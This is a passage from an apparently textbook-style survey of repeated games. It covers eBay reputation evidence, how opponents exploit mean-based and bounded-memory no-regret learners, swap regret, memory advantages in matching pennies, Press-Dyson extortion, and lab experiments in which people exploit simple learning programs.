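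Noise is probably the most important practical difference between Pei's model and a real marketplace. Pei's short windows work because a single lapse reveals that the seller is strategic, but a single bad review hardly ever does. When reviews are noisy, buyers learn little about a seller from a window of four, and the extra accuracy of a longer window may matter more than the lost guarantee. None of these models gives a formula for that trade-off, so the cutoff of five in the example is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as advice to a marketplace.

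### Evidence from eBay

In a 2010 paper, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reconstructed the feedback histories of eBay sellers. A typical seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings had much less effect.

This supports the idea that buyers react most strongly when a seller loses a perfect record, the condition under which longer windows could make patient sellers more honest. It also fits buyers who reason about a seller's record better than buyers who look only at the average, since a single negative rating barely changes an experienced seller's average.

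The second negative rating also arrived about 25% faster than the first. Sellers may make less effort once they no longer have a perfect record to protect, as a strategic seller in Pei's model might after losing its reputation. But the pattern alone can't distinguish this from buyers becoming more willing to complain once somebody else has, or from a seller's service getting worse for reasons unrelated to strategy.

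Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site, and those who left received more negative feedback just before leaving than over their careers as a whole. Some were probably exploiting the reputations they had built up before they disappeared. Others may have left because the bad ratings had ruined their business. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers tended to start out mainly as buyers, which let them collect positive feedback from purchases before they had much to sell. If a score counts that feedback in full, a manipulator can easily build up a good reputation, whatever the length of the window.

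The study provides little evidence about how long a rating window should be, because eBay showed the same kind of record for every seller in the sample. In 2008 eBay began to calculate its percentage of positive feedback from the last 12 months only, but that year it also stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. Buyers could then complain more freely, so comparing ratings before and after would mix the effects of the two changes. A clearer test would be to randomly assign different windows to similar sellers and compare complaints and refunds as well as ratings, because changing the window changes the displayed rating even if nobody behaves differently.

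## A learner that plays whatever has worked best so far

Some learners keep a running total of what each possible action would have earned so far and mostly play the action with the highest total, without forming any beliefs about the other side. Pricing and bidding software can work this way. The method has strong guarantees, some of which hold even against a hostile opponent, but a manipulator who knows the rule can predict what the learner will do next and plan hundreds of rounds ahead.

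### Regret, Hedge and mean-based learners

Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds and finds out after each one how many points every action would have earned. If the best single action would have earned 600 points in total and the learner earned 570, its regret is the difference, 30 points, or 0.03 per round. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever rewards the opponent chooses.

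*Hedge* is a standard no-regret method. It plays each action with a probability proportional to

e^(η × the action's total so far)

where η sets how strongly it favours the leader. With η = 0.1, an action that is 30 points ahead of another is e³, or about 20, times as likely. With a well-chosen η and d actions, regret per round is at most √(ln d/T), which is about 0.008 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

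The randomness matters when totals are close. *Mean-Based Algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes two options that take turns giving a reward, arranged so that the option with the higher total is always about to give nothing. A learner that always plays the option with the higher total earns almost nothing, although sticking with either option would have been rewarded half the time. Hedge avoids this problem because it plays both options about equally often when they are nearly tied.

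Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matt Weinberg introduced the term *mean-based* in 2018 for a class of learners that includes common versions of Hedge and EXP3. A learner is mean-based if, whenever an action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner plays that action with probability at most γ, where γ is a small number that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the learner has at most a 5% chance of playing an action that is more than 500 points behind.

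An opponent can use this property to predict what the learner will do. Braverman and his co-authors used it to show how a seller can exploit a mean-based bidder in repeated auctions. The seller starts with low prices, so high bids earn the bidder a lot. When the seller raises prices, the bidder keeps bidding high because the early profits still give high bids the best total.

### Top for half the game, then Bottom

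A small game from Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, shows the same exploit without an auction. The opponent chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
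| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent could earn by announcing a fixed mix of Top and Bottom and letting the learner choose its best reply. It is a version of the commitment payoff that allows random mixes. In this game it is zero. If the announced mix has Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid and the opponent loses 2 per round. If it has Bottom half the time or less, the opponent earns at most zero on average against Left or Right.

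Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner simply plays the action with the highest total. The opponent plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times:

| Stage | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Opponent's earnings so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 500 rounds of Top | 5 | −500 | 0 | About 0 |
| After 5 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −495 | 0 | About 0 |
| After 495 more rounds of Bottom | −495 | 0 | 0 | About 990 |

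During the first half, the learner plays Left and the opponent earns nothing. Left's small lead disappears after five rounds of Bottom. The learner should then switch to Mid, which earns 1 point per round against Bottom, but Mid did so badly in the first half that the learner plays Right instead. The opponent then collects 2 points per round until the game ends.

The opponent averages 0.99 per round, and no plan could do much better. This learner plays Right only while the opponent has played Bottom no more often than Top, so the opponent can collect the 2 points in at most about half the rounds.

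Hedge would keep mixing Left and Right for longer, because their totals are close. Deng and colleagues therefore set the small payoff to √γ instead of 0.01. Left's total then passes the learner's threshold of γT after a fraction √γ of the game, and this fraction approaches zero as the game gets longer. They prove that the opponent's average payoff approaches 1 per round against every mean-based learner.

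Against a learner with full memory, the trick works only once. After round 1,000, Left is 495 points behind Right and gains 0.01 points on it each time the opponent plays Top. Restoring Left's lead would take 49,500 rounds, and the opponent would lose 2 points in each. The opponent therefore has to know roughly when the game will end.

### The same game against learners that forget

The following comparison uses the same payoffs but isn't from the paper. One learner erases its totals every 1,000 rounds, while another uses a sliding window, playing whatever earned the most over the last 1,000 rounds.

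Erasing the learner's memory gives no protection here, because every block is a new game. The opponent can play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500 in every block, earning 990 points each time. It no longer needs to know when the game will end, only when the learner restarts.

The sliding window makes the exploit much harder to repeat. Suppose the window contains only Top. The opponent can then play Bottom 500 times and earn about 980 points before Mid catches up. To start again, it has to clear those 500 rounds of Bottom out of the window by playing Top. The first 500 rounds of Top only replace old Tops, and the Bottoms begin to leave after that. The learner plays Mid or Right for nearly all of this time, so the opponent loses about 1,980 points. Over a full cycle of 1,500 rounds, the opponent has a net loss of about 1,000 points.

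But the opponent can repeat 9 rounds of Bottom followed by 990 of Top instead of running the full cycle. This pattern is one round shorter than the window, so the last of the old Bottoms are still in the window while the opponent plays new ones. This overlap is just enough to make the learner prefer Right for most of those 9 rounds and Left for almost all the others. The opponent then earns 14 points every 999 rounds.

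It can't do much better than this in the long run. The learner returns to Left only when Bottom makes up less than about 1% of the window, and counting the Bottoms this allows gives a limit of about 0.04 points per round.

| Learner's memory | Opponent's best average over a million rounds | What the opponent needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | About 0.99 | When the game ends |
| Erased every 1,000 rounds | About 0.99 | When the learner restarts |
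| Last 1,000 rounds | Between 0.014 and 0.04 | The length of the window |

The remaining profit comes from the learner's small payoff of 0.01 and shrinks as that payoff shrinks. Exponential decay removes even this profit, apart from a one-off gain. While Bottom has less than half of the total weight, each play of Bottom raises its share by more than a play of Top lowers it. The opponent therefore always loses more restoring the learner's old preferences than it earned by exploiting them.

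So how a learner forgets matters a great deal in this game. This result depends on the payoffs, especially on how much the opponent loses while it restores the learner's preferences. It also covers only learners that follow their totals exactly. Sliding windows can be dangerous in simpler games, so the result doesn't show that they are safe in general.

### Why a sliding window can cause constant regret

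Schneider and Vodrahalli (2022), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, study learners whose choices depend only on the last M rounds. Such limits arise when organisations have to delete old data after a fixed time, or when language models can use only a limited amount of recent text. They prove that running Hedge, or any other mean-based method, on just the last M rounds fails, because the regret can stay at about 1/18 per round however large M is.

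Their proof uses two options and the following sequence of rewards:

| Rounds | Which option pays 1 point | What the learner earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First M | Option 1 | M |
| Next 2M/3 | Option 2 | M/6 |
| Next M/3 | Option 1 | 0 |
| Last M | Neither | 0 |

In the second stage, the learner takes M/2 rounds to detect that option 2 has become better. The third stage harms the learner most. Option 1 gives rewards again, but each new reward pushes an old reward from option 1 out of the window, so its total doesn't rise. The learner stays with option 2 and earns nothing. The last stage empties the window so that the opponent can repeat the sequence. Always playing option 1 would have earned 4M/3, while the learner earned 7M/6. The difference of M/6 over 3M rounds is 1/18 per round.

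A simpler sequence does even more harm to a learner that follows its totals exactly. Suppose the window covers 100 rounds and the paying option changes every 55 rounds. The last 100 rounds and the next ten then make up one full cycle, in which each option pays 55 times. If option 2 is about to pay for the next ten rounds, it paid in only 45 of the last 100, so it is ten points behind and the learner chooses option 1. Overall, it chooses the wrong option about 92% of the time.

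The table compares several learners on this sequence. Each plays whichever option has the higher total, and the decay rate matches the noise of the window:

| Learner | Average reward per round |
| --- | --- |
| Either option alone | 0.50 |
| Full memory | 0.50 |
| Sliding window of 100 rounds | 0.08 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Memory erased every 100 rounds | 0.54 |

Exponential decay does well because old rewards fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. Srivatsa and colleagues suspected that an attacker would match its switching period to the length of the stored history, and this example shows how well that can work.

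An opponent that profits from the learner's mistakes could choose such a sequence on purpose. A no-regret learner with full memory would be much safer. Deng and colleagues prove that such a learner holds the opponent to its Stackelberg value, apart from an amount per round that vanishes in long games, if either

- one side's gain is always the other's loss, or
- the learner has only two actions.

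A learner that runs Hedge on a sliding window no longer has low regret, so it loses both guarantees. The window that nearly eliminated the Top-then-Bottom exploit can therefore make a learner exploitable in games where full memory would have protected it.

### Better ways to use the last M rounds

A learner with a short memory can still have low regret. If it runs Hedge and erases its memory every M rounds, its regret per round is at most √(ln d/M). Hedge does nearly as well as the best action within each block, and playing each block's best action earns at least as much as playing any single action for the whole game. For two actions, the bound is about 0.083 with M = 100 and 0.008 with M = 10,000.

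Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that no method limited to the last M rounds can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose one option gives a reward with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/2 + 1/√M. Random variation in the average of M observations is about as large as that difference, so the learner can't reliably tell which option is better. With full memory, it eventually could.

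Erasing makes the learner perform worse after each restart, even when nothing has changed, because it has to learn everything again. Schneider and Vodrahalli propose AverageRestart, which avoids these regular drops and has the same bound on regret as periodic erasing. In each round, the learner picks a random starting point within the last M rounds and runs Hedge on everything from there to the present. The latest round is always included, and the oldest is included with probability 1/M. With the switching sequence above, a version that always plays the action with the highest total earns about 0.53 per round.

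They suggest that the idea might also help where mean-based learners fail, and it does help in the Top-then-Bottom game. If the random starting points reach back over the whole length of the game, many of them fall within the recent run of Bottom, where Mid looks best. An opponent that still switches from Top to Bottom only once does best to wait until three quarters of the game have passed, and it averages about 0.25 per round. That is a quarter of what it earned before, but still above the Stackelberg value of zero. This figure again comes from a separate calculation, not from the paper.

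Schneider and Vodrahalli also prove that a learner can't have low regret if it applies the same rule in every round and ignores the order of the last M rewards. Suppose option 1 pays in 60 of 100 rounds and option 2 pays in the other 40, and this sequence keeps repeating. Every window of 100 rounds contains the same rewards in a different order. A rule that ignores order must therefore play option 1 with the same probability every time, and this probability must be close to 1 to keep regret low. The same argument applies to other majorities. Such a rule must behave much like a mean-based one, so it also has high regret on the bad sequence.

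In their simulations of 1,000 rounds with a 150-round window, the learners that used only recent rounds clearly did better than ordinary Hedge when rewards drifted up and down. On the bad sequence, learners that restarted did better than the best single option, but the learner with a plain window had large regret. The tests used only two artificial settings, with ten runs of each, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often such sequences occur in practice.

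### Being exploited without having any regret

The learner that erases its memory has nearly the lowest regret possible with M rounds of memory, yet the opponent exploits it fully in the Top-then-Bottom game. This is possible because regret doesn't measure what the opponent gains.

In the 1,000-round example, the learner earns 0.01 in each of the first 500 rounds, for a total of 5 points. It loses 5 points in the five rounds before Left's lead disappears, then earns zero with Right, so its final score is zero. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned zero, and playing Left throughout would have lost 495 points. The learner therefore has no regret, although the opponent has earned 990 points.

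Durmann and Kleber prove a general version for this game. Against any mean-based learner, the exploit causes regret of at most about

(1.5√γ + 2γ) × T

which becomes negligible per round as γ shrinks. They argue that these learners are "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable, and that being predictable can even help a learner, much as a binding promise can. They cite studies of contracts and price competition in which both sides sometimes benefit.

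The learner lost little by being exploited, because it would have earned only zero or slightly more if the opponent had committed to its best fixed mix. The opponent's 990 points did not come from the learner. In an auction, by contrast, a seller that raises its price takes money directly from the bidder, and a bidder with no regret may still pay far more than it would have paid a seller that couldn't manipulate it.

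Low regret is also weaker evidence of good play than it sounds. It means only that no single action, played throughout, would have done much better against the moves the opponent actually made. It doesn't account for how the opponent might have moved against a different learner, or for how much the learner could have gained by changing actions at the right time. In the example, switching to Mid instead of Right would have earned 495 points.

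Being mean-based doesn't guarantee low regret either. Durmann and Kleber construct mean-based learners whose regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, and show that EXP3, suitably tuned, is both mean-based and no-regret. Someone choosing a learning method therefore has to check each property separately.

### Sorting the past by the learner's own actions

Another possible defence against missing those 495 points is to keep *swap regret* low. For each action the learner played, swap regret measures how much more it would have earned by always replacing that action with another. In the Top-then-Bottom game, the opponent played Bottom in all 495 rounds in which the learner played Right. Mid would have earned 1 point in each, so the learner's swap regret is 495 even though its ordinary regret is zero.

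A *no-swap-regret* learner is one whose swap regret per round also approaches zero. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to build one from ordinary no-regret learners. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't average noticeably more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner in a long game.

Across all the rounds in which the learner plays Right, the opponent plays some mix of Top and Bottom. If swap regret is low, Right must be nearly the best reply to that mix. The opponent therefore earns no more in those rounds than it could have earned by announcing the mix in advance, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true of the rounds with Left and the rounds with Mid, and therefore of the whole game.

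This defence doesn't require the learner to forget anything. The learner played Left during the first half of the game, so that half can't distort its judgement of Right.

The argument also explains why an ordinary no-regret learner is safe when it has only two actions. There are only three replacements to consider: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or swapping the two. Low ordinary regret rules out large gains from the first two replacements, and the gain from swapping is the sum of those gains. In the customised-goods example, the buyer could only keep the whole order or return part of it. A seller that committed to customising exactly 80% of its orders would earn 0.84 per order. If the same buyer kept coming back and used a no-regret method, the seller couldn't average noticeably more than 0.84, however it timed its cheating.

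This protection is limited because the Stackelberg value can itself be high. Deng and colleagues show that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to that value against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action that a mix of its other actions always matches or beats. The opponent plays nearly its best fixed mix, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is clearly the learner's best one. Avoiding swap regret therefore prevents the opponent from profiting by changing its play over time, but the opponent can still profit by committing to a fixed mix.

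Schneider and Vodrahalli leave swap regret with bounded memory for future work, but at least part of the answer is simple for periodic erasing. If a no-swap-regret learner restarts every M rounds, each block is a shorter game in which the same limit applies, with an excess per round that shrinks as M grows. The erased learner in the earlier comparison was exploitable because it followed its totals, and the restarts only let the opponent repeat the exploit.

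### How hard it is to find the best exploit

The best plan against a mean-based learner is much harder to find in larger games. Deng and colleagues describe the search as steering a point through space. The point's coordinates are the total payoffs of the learner's actions so far, and each move by the opponent shifts it. Each action has its own region, where its total is the highest. The opponent looks for the path that keeps the point in the regions where the opponent profits most. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best path is fairly simple, but leave open how to compute it.

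*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that no efficient method can solve this problem in general, or even come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result covers any mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, whereas an earlier one covered only Hedge. It holds even if the opponent knows the learner's exact rule and can randomise in every round.

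In the constructed games, the opponent can build up the learner's total for an action and then earn a reward each time the learner plays it. Each such action corresponds to a point in a network. If the opponent builds up the totals for two actions whose points are connected, the total for another action overtakes them, so the learner switches to that action and the rewards stop. To earn a lot, the opponent has to find a large set of points with no two connected, which is known to be hard even to do approximately.

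A learner shouldn't rely on the difficulty of computing the best plan against it for protection. The games in the hardness proof have many actions, and the number grows with the length of the game. In a game as small as Deng and colleagues' example, the best plan is easy to work out by hand. An opponent also doesn't need a nearly optimal plan to do serious damage. The proof concerns learners that add up rewards from the whole game, so it doesn't show that a learner with a sliding window is hard to exploit.

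When one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent doesn't need to plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if it plays its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible plan's by no more than the guaranteed limit on the learner's regret.

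## Repeated games against an opponent with a longer memory

A player that follows a fixed rule is predictable, and in some games being predictable is enough to make it lose. In *matching pennies*, two players each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same time. The matcher wins a dollar from the other player if the coins match and pays the other player a dollar if they differ.

A matcher that always shows the side its opponent has shown more often does badly against an opponent who knows the rule, as does the learner that always plays the option with the higher total. The matcher loses every round, and so does a matcher with any other deterministic rule the opponent knows, whether it uses the last three rounds or the whole record.

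A matcher that flips a coin each round needs no memory and breaks even on average against every opponent, but it can't exploit any of them. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, always showing heads would earn the matcher an average of 40 cents per round. A learner such as Hedge can partly exploit such a bias while limiting its losses, but Schneider and Vodrahalli's regret bounds imply that a shorter memory weakens the guarantee on those losses.

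### How quickly an opponent can learn the rule

A short memory makes a player weaker if the opponent has to discover the player's rule by playing. A round of matching pennies can end in four ways, so there are 4^m possible histories of the last m rounds, which is 64 for m = 3 and about a million for m = 10. A deterministic rule makes the same move whenever the same history recurs. The opponent can therefore guess the first time a history occurs, record the player's move, and predict it correctly whenever that history recurs.

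Against a player with a three-round memory, the opponent mispredicts at most three times before the memory fills up and at most 64 times afterwards, so it wins at least 9,933 rounds of a 10,000-round game. This argument gives no guarantee against a ten-round memory in a game of that length, because there are more possible situations than rounds.

Many rules are simpler than their memory length suggests. There are about a million possible ten-round histories of both players' moves, but a matcher that only counts its opponent's heads over the last ten rounds distinguishes just 11 situations.

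*Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009) uses a more general argument. If the opponent can list N rules that the player might be using, it can predict the move that most of the remaining rules would make, then cross out every rule that was wrong. Each misprediction removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the opponent mispredicts at most log₂ N times. If the player runs one of 1,000 known programs, that is at most nine mispredictions, even if every program uses the full history. A long memory therefore protects a deterministic player only if the opponent can't narrow down how the player uses it.

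### How much longer the opponent's memory has to be

Game theorists have studied players who each pick a deterministic rule at random before the game and then stick to it, as if a designer had randomised a program's settings once. This case falls between playing a known rule and randomising afresh in every round. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, notes that the theory of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, would be trivial if players could randomise afresh in every round.

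Lehrer (1988), in *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies*, studied players with *bounded recall*, whose moves depend only on the last so many rounds. Suppose one player recalls n rounds and the other recalls m(n), which is larger. If

log m(n)/n → 0 as n grows,

then the player with the shorter memory can secure nearly the value of a single round, which is zero in matching pennies. A memory of n² or even n¹⁰ rounds therefore gives the opponent no advantage in the limit. To gain a lasting one, its memory has to grow exponentially with n.

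In the proof that Neyman sets out, the player with the shorter memory flips a coin many times before the game and repeats the resulting sequence for ever. The sequence has to satisfy two conditions:

- The player must be able to find its place. It can do this if no run of n moves occurs twice in the sequence, because the last n moves then determine the next one. In a sequence of L coin flips, the chance of a repeat is less than L²/2 × 2^(−n).
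- The sequence must be much longer than the opponent's memory. The opponent starts each cycle with one of at most 4^m possible memories. For each of these, the chance of predicting L coin flips noticeably better than half the time falls exponentially with L. If L is large enough compared with m, the opponent is unlikely to have any memory that would help.

The first condition requires n to grow only with the logarithm of L. Applying both to matching pennies gives the following memory lengths, which keep the opponent's average winnings below about 5.3 cents per round:

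| Opponent's memory | Length of the random sequence | Memory the player needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 rounds | 1 million | 60 rounds |
| 100,000 rounds | 100 million | 74 rounds |
| 10 million rounds | 10 billion | 87 rounds |

These figures understate how much the player with the shorter memory has to store, because bounded recall counts only the past rounds that a rule depends on. It doesn't count the million-move sequence, which is part of the rule itself.

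*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) measures a player's memory by the number of states in a *finite automaton*. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Repeating a sequence of n moves takes n states. An automaton can also be designed to keep some facts and discard others. A shop's software needs only one extra state to record permanently that a customer once bounced a cheque, whereas a sliding window eventually loses that fact.

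Ben-Porath's theorem closely resembles Lehrer's. If one player has n states and the other has Q(n), with Q(n) at least n and ln Q(n)/n → 0, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. The player with the smaller machine again repeats a random sequence, this time n moves long. The larger machine carries only its current state from one cycle to the next, so it starts each cycle in one of Q(n) states, and from each state it has an exponentially small chance of predicting the sequence well. In matching pennies, a random cycle of 10,000 moves almost certainly limits a machine with a billion states to average winnings of less than ten cents per round.

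An exponentially larger machine does win. Against a machine with n states, Neyman describes a larger one that guesses its opponent's next n moves at random and plays the winning reply to each. After a wrong guess, it tries a new one. If all n moves are right, the smaller machine must have returned to an earlier state. The larger machine then also guesses where the loop began. If that guess is right, the same moves repeat forever and the larger machine wins every round.

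In matching pennies, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(n × 2^n). For n = 10, a machine with about 307,000 states can make enough attempts to succeed at least 95% of the time, although this may take about three million rounds. Ben-Porath's own proof used a machine that first identifies its opponent, and for n = 10 that machine could need about 10²⁴ states.

Neyman and Okada also consider a player whose memory grows during the game, facing an opponent who remembers everything. In matching pennies, the player eventually loses almost every round if its memory at round t grows more slowly than ½ log₂ t, and can break even if its memory grows faster than 2 log₂ t. At the millionth round, these rates correspond to about 10 and 40 rounds of memory. The lower figure fits the earlier count, since a ten-round memory allows about a million situations and the opponent has had about a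 million rounds to learn them.

*The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) improves on these results with an explicit formula for the game's approximate value, given its length and how much each player recalls.

### When a small difference in memory matters

The exponential gap depends on whether the player can choose its rule at random. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala (2007), in *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality*, study players who fix their whole sequence of moves in advance. The first player's sequence is deterministic, and the second player knows it when choosing its own.

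If both players have the same memory, the second can produce a sequence that wins every round. But if the first player can recall one more of its own moves than the second can, it can win nearly half the rounds when both memories are long. A similar result holds for players whose sequences must repeat within a set number of moves. For example, a player that keeps repeating eight heads and then eight tails wins exactly half the rounds against an opponent whose sequence must repeat within ten moves, because the opponent knows what is coming but can't produce a sequence that exploits it.

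Small differences in memory can also matter when several players coordinate against one. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the third player loses a dollar whenever all three coins match. She can hold her average loss to 25 cents if the other two flip their coins independently, but it rises to 50 cents if they can always show the same side as each other without her predicting which.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, explain how two players can coordinate against a third during the game by repeating a sequence longer than her memory. She can counter this by using her own moves to record what happened before her memory begins. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of coordination per round is at most proportional to the two players' memory length divided by hers. To prevent coordination, her memory therefore has to be many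 times longer than theirs, but it need not be exponentially longer.

### Why a longer memory gains nothing against a known one-round rule

William Press and Freeman Dyson proved a different kind of result in 2012 for the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

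Suppose one player follows a fixed strategy in which the chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. Press and Dyson showed that for any long-memory strategy the opponent uses, some strategy that also uses only the previous round would give each player the same average score as the long-memory one.

Write h for the result of the last round and H for everything before it. The fixed player makes move x with probability P(x | h), and the opponent makes move y with probability P(y | h, H). Since the fixed player ignores H, the chance of both moves together is

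P(x | h) × P(y | h, H)

Averaging over all the earlier histories that can precede h gives

P(x | h) × P(y | h)

where P(y | h) is simply how often the opponent makes move y after h. An opponent that remembers only h and uses these frequencies as its probabilities therefore produces every pair of moves equally often, and both players' scores stay the same.

For example, suppose the fixed player cooperates whenever its opponent has just cooperated, and forgives a defection half the time. The opponent's average score in a round then depends on its own last two moves:

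| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated last round | 3 | 5 |
| Defected last round | 1.5 | 3 |

The opponent earns 3 by repeating either move. It earns 5 by switching to defection, but must switch back, earning 1.5, before it can do so again. Alternating therefore averages 3.25, which is the best the opponent can do with any amount of memory.

An opponent that defects in every third round needs to remember two rounds, and earns an average payoff of 3.17 per round. It could earn the same average while remembering only one round, by always cooperating after its own defection and defecting with probability 1/2 after its own cooperation.

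The theorem compares strategies but doesn't cover how the opponent finds a good one. Suppose the opponent doesn't know how often the fixed player forgives a defection. It does best by always cooperating if the rate is below one third, alternating if the rate is between one third and three fifths, and always defecting if the rate is above three fifths. From a record of 100 responses to its defections, the opponent could estimate the rate with a standard error of about 0.05, which is usually enough to choose well when the true rate is one half. An opponent that remembered only one round couldn't keep that record.

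This also explains why the theorem is compatible with Ben-Porath's result that an exponentially larger machine wins. In that result, the player with the smaller machine draws a rule at random, so the opponent needs the extra states to find a reply that works. If the opponent already knew the rule, a simple reply would be enough.

### One-round strategies that extort

Press and Dyson also found that a player with one round of memory can force a fixed relationship between the two scores. One such *extortionate* strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

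| Previous round | Chance of cooperating |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can't change this relationship by having a longer memory. It does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 while the extortioner gets 3.73. An opponent that gradually adjusts its play to raise its own score may therefore end up giving the extortioner the highest score possible.

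The opponent can refuse by always defecting, which gives both players a payoff of 1 per round. The extortioner then loses about 2.73 per round and the opponent only 0.91, so refusing may benefit the opponent if the extortioner is likely to give in.

Extortion also does badly in a population where successful strategies spread. Two extortioners who meet each score 1, so extortion becomes less profitable as it becomes more common. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that extortionate strategies tend to evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners can persist if they recognise and cooperate with each other, but this advantage is likely to be temporary, because other strategies evolve to defeat that recognition. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in the same year that evolution can favour generous strategies, which accept a lower score than their opponent's whenever cooperation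 breaks down.

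## People playing against learning algorithms in the laboratory

Most of the exploits described so far assume an opponent who knows the learner's rule and can work out a good plan against it. Economists have tested whether people facing a learning program for the first time can exploit it without knowing its rule or a good plan. In most of these experiments, people play a simple game against a computer for points or money.

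### A market with one human firm

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, used a market with two firms, one run by a person and the other by a program. In each of 40 rounds both firms choose a quantity at the same time. The price is 109 minus the total quantity, but never below zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. Unless the price reaches zero, a firm that makes x units while the other makes y therefore earns

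x × (108 − x − y)

If one firm makes y units, the other's best reply is to make (108 − y)/2. When both make 36 units, each is making its best reply and earns 1,296 points. A firm can earn more by leading, which means making 54 units every time. The other firm's best reply is then 27 units, so the leader earns 1,458 points and the follower 729. If both firms make 54 units, neither earns anything.

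The researchers wrote five programs:

| Program | How it chooses its next quantity | How much of the past it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best reply | Makes the best reply to the person's last quantity | One round |
| Fictitious play | Makes the best reply to all the person's past quantities, weighted equally | The whole game |
| Imitation | Copies the person's last quantity if it earned more than its own, and otherwise repeats its own | One round |
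| Reinforcement | Favours quantities close to those that have earned it the most in total | The whole game |
| Trial and error | Moves by 4 units, and reverses direction if its profit fell | Two rounds |

The first three also added a small random error to each quantity, and the trial-and-error rule moved in the wrong direction a fifth of the time. The players knew they faced a program with a fixed rule, but not which rule.

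The experiment had 681 first-time players, who together played another 580 games. Only 50 of them played in a laboratory and earned money for their points. The rest played online, where the only reward was a place on a public high-score table.

### Which programs people could exploit

The table shows average quantities for online players who could see the full history and for paid players. The last column comes from a companion paper, *Incentives for Subjects in Internet Experiments* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2008), which analysed the first games of 705 people. It gives their profit per round relative to that of people who played against best reply, adjusted for differences such as pay and training in economics.

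| Program | Online: person / program | Paid: person / program | Person's profit per round, compared with best reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best reply | 52.0 / 27.8 | 48.7 / 29.3 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 / 31.9 | 41.3 / 33.8 | −33 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 / 32.1 | 38.5 / 35.0 | −168 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 / 35.7 | 42.8 / 37.6 | −257 |
| Imitation | 46.4 / 48.4 | 40.3 / 45.4 | −814 |

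People earned more than every program except imitation. But first-time players averaged slightly less than 1,296 points against best reply, fictitious play, and trial and error, so many of them had lowered the program's profit without raising their own. With practice, the average rose above 1,296 against best reply and fictitious play.

High profits could also come from good forecasting, so Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who always knew the program's next quantity, including its random error, and chose the most profitable response for that round alone. People who had played before earned more than this simulated player against the best-reply, reinforcement, and trial-and-error programs. They couldn't have forecast better than the simulated player, so they must have influenced what the programs did later.

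The reinforcement program produced the widest range of profits. It adds each profit to a running total for the chosen quantity and smaller amounts to the totals for nearby quantities, then picks each quantity with probability proportional to its total. The totals start so low that one early round with a profit of 1,000 gives the program almost an even chance of staying within five units of the same quantity. The most successful player in the experiment averaged 2,117 points per round against a program that had settled on about 10 units. Dürsch and colleagues put this down to luck, but it also shows how strongly a rule that never discounts old observations can depend on its first few.

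### Steering a program that remembers one round

The easiest way to exploit the best-reply program was to lead, by keeping output high and letting the program adjust. One of the top players produced 55 units in each of the 40 rounds, and the program soon settled at around 27. Against this program, 19% of first-time players produced at least 50 units in 36 or more rounds, and the share rose to 32% in repeat games.

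Another player found something better, a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Without the random errors, it works as follows:

| Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit | Program's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |
| Average | | 1,520 | 421 |

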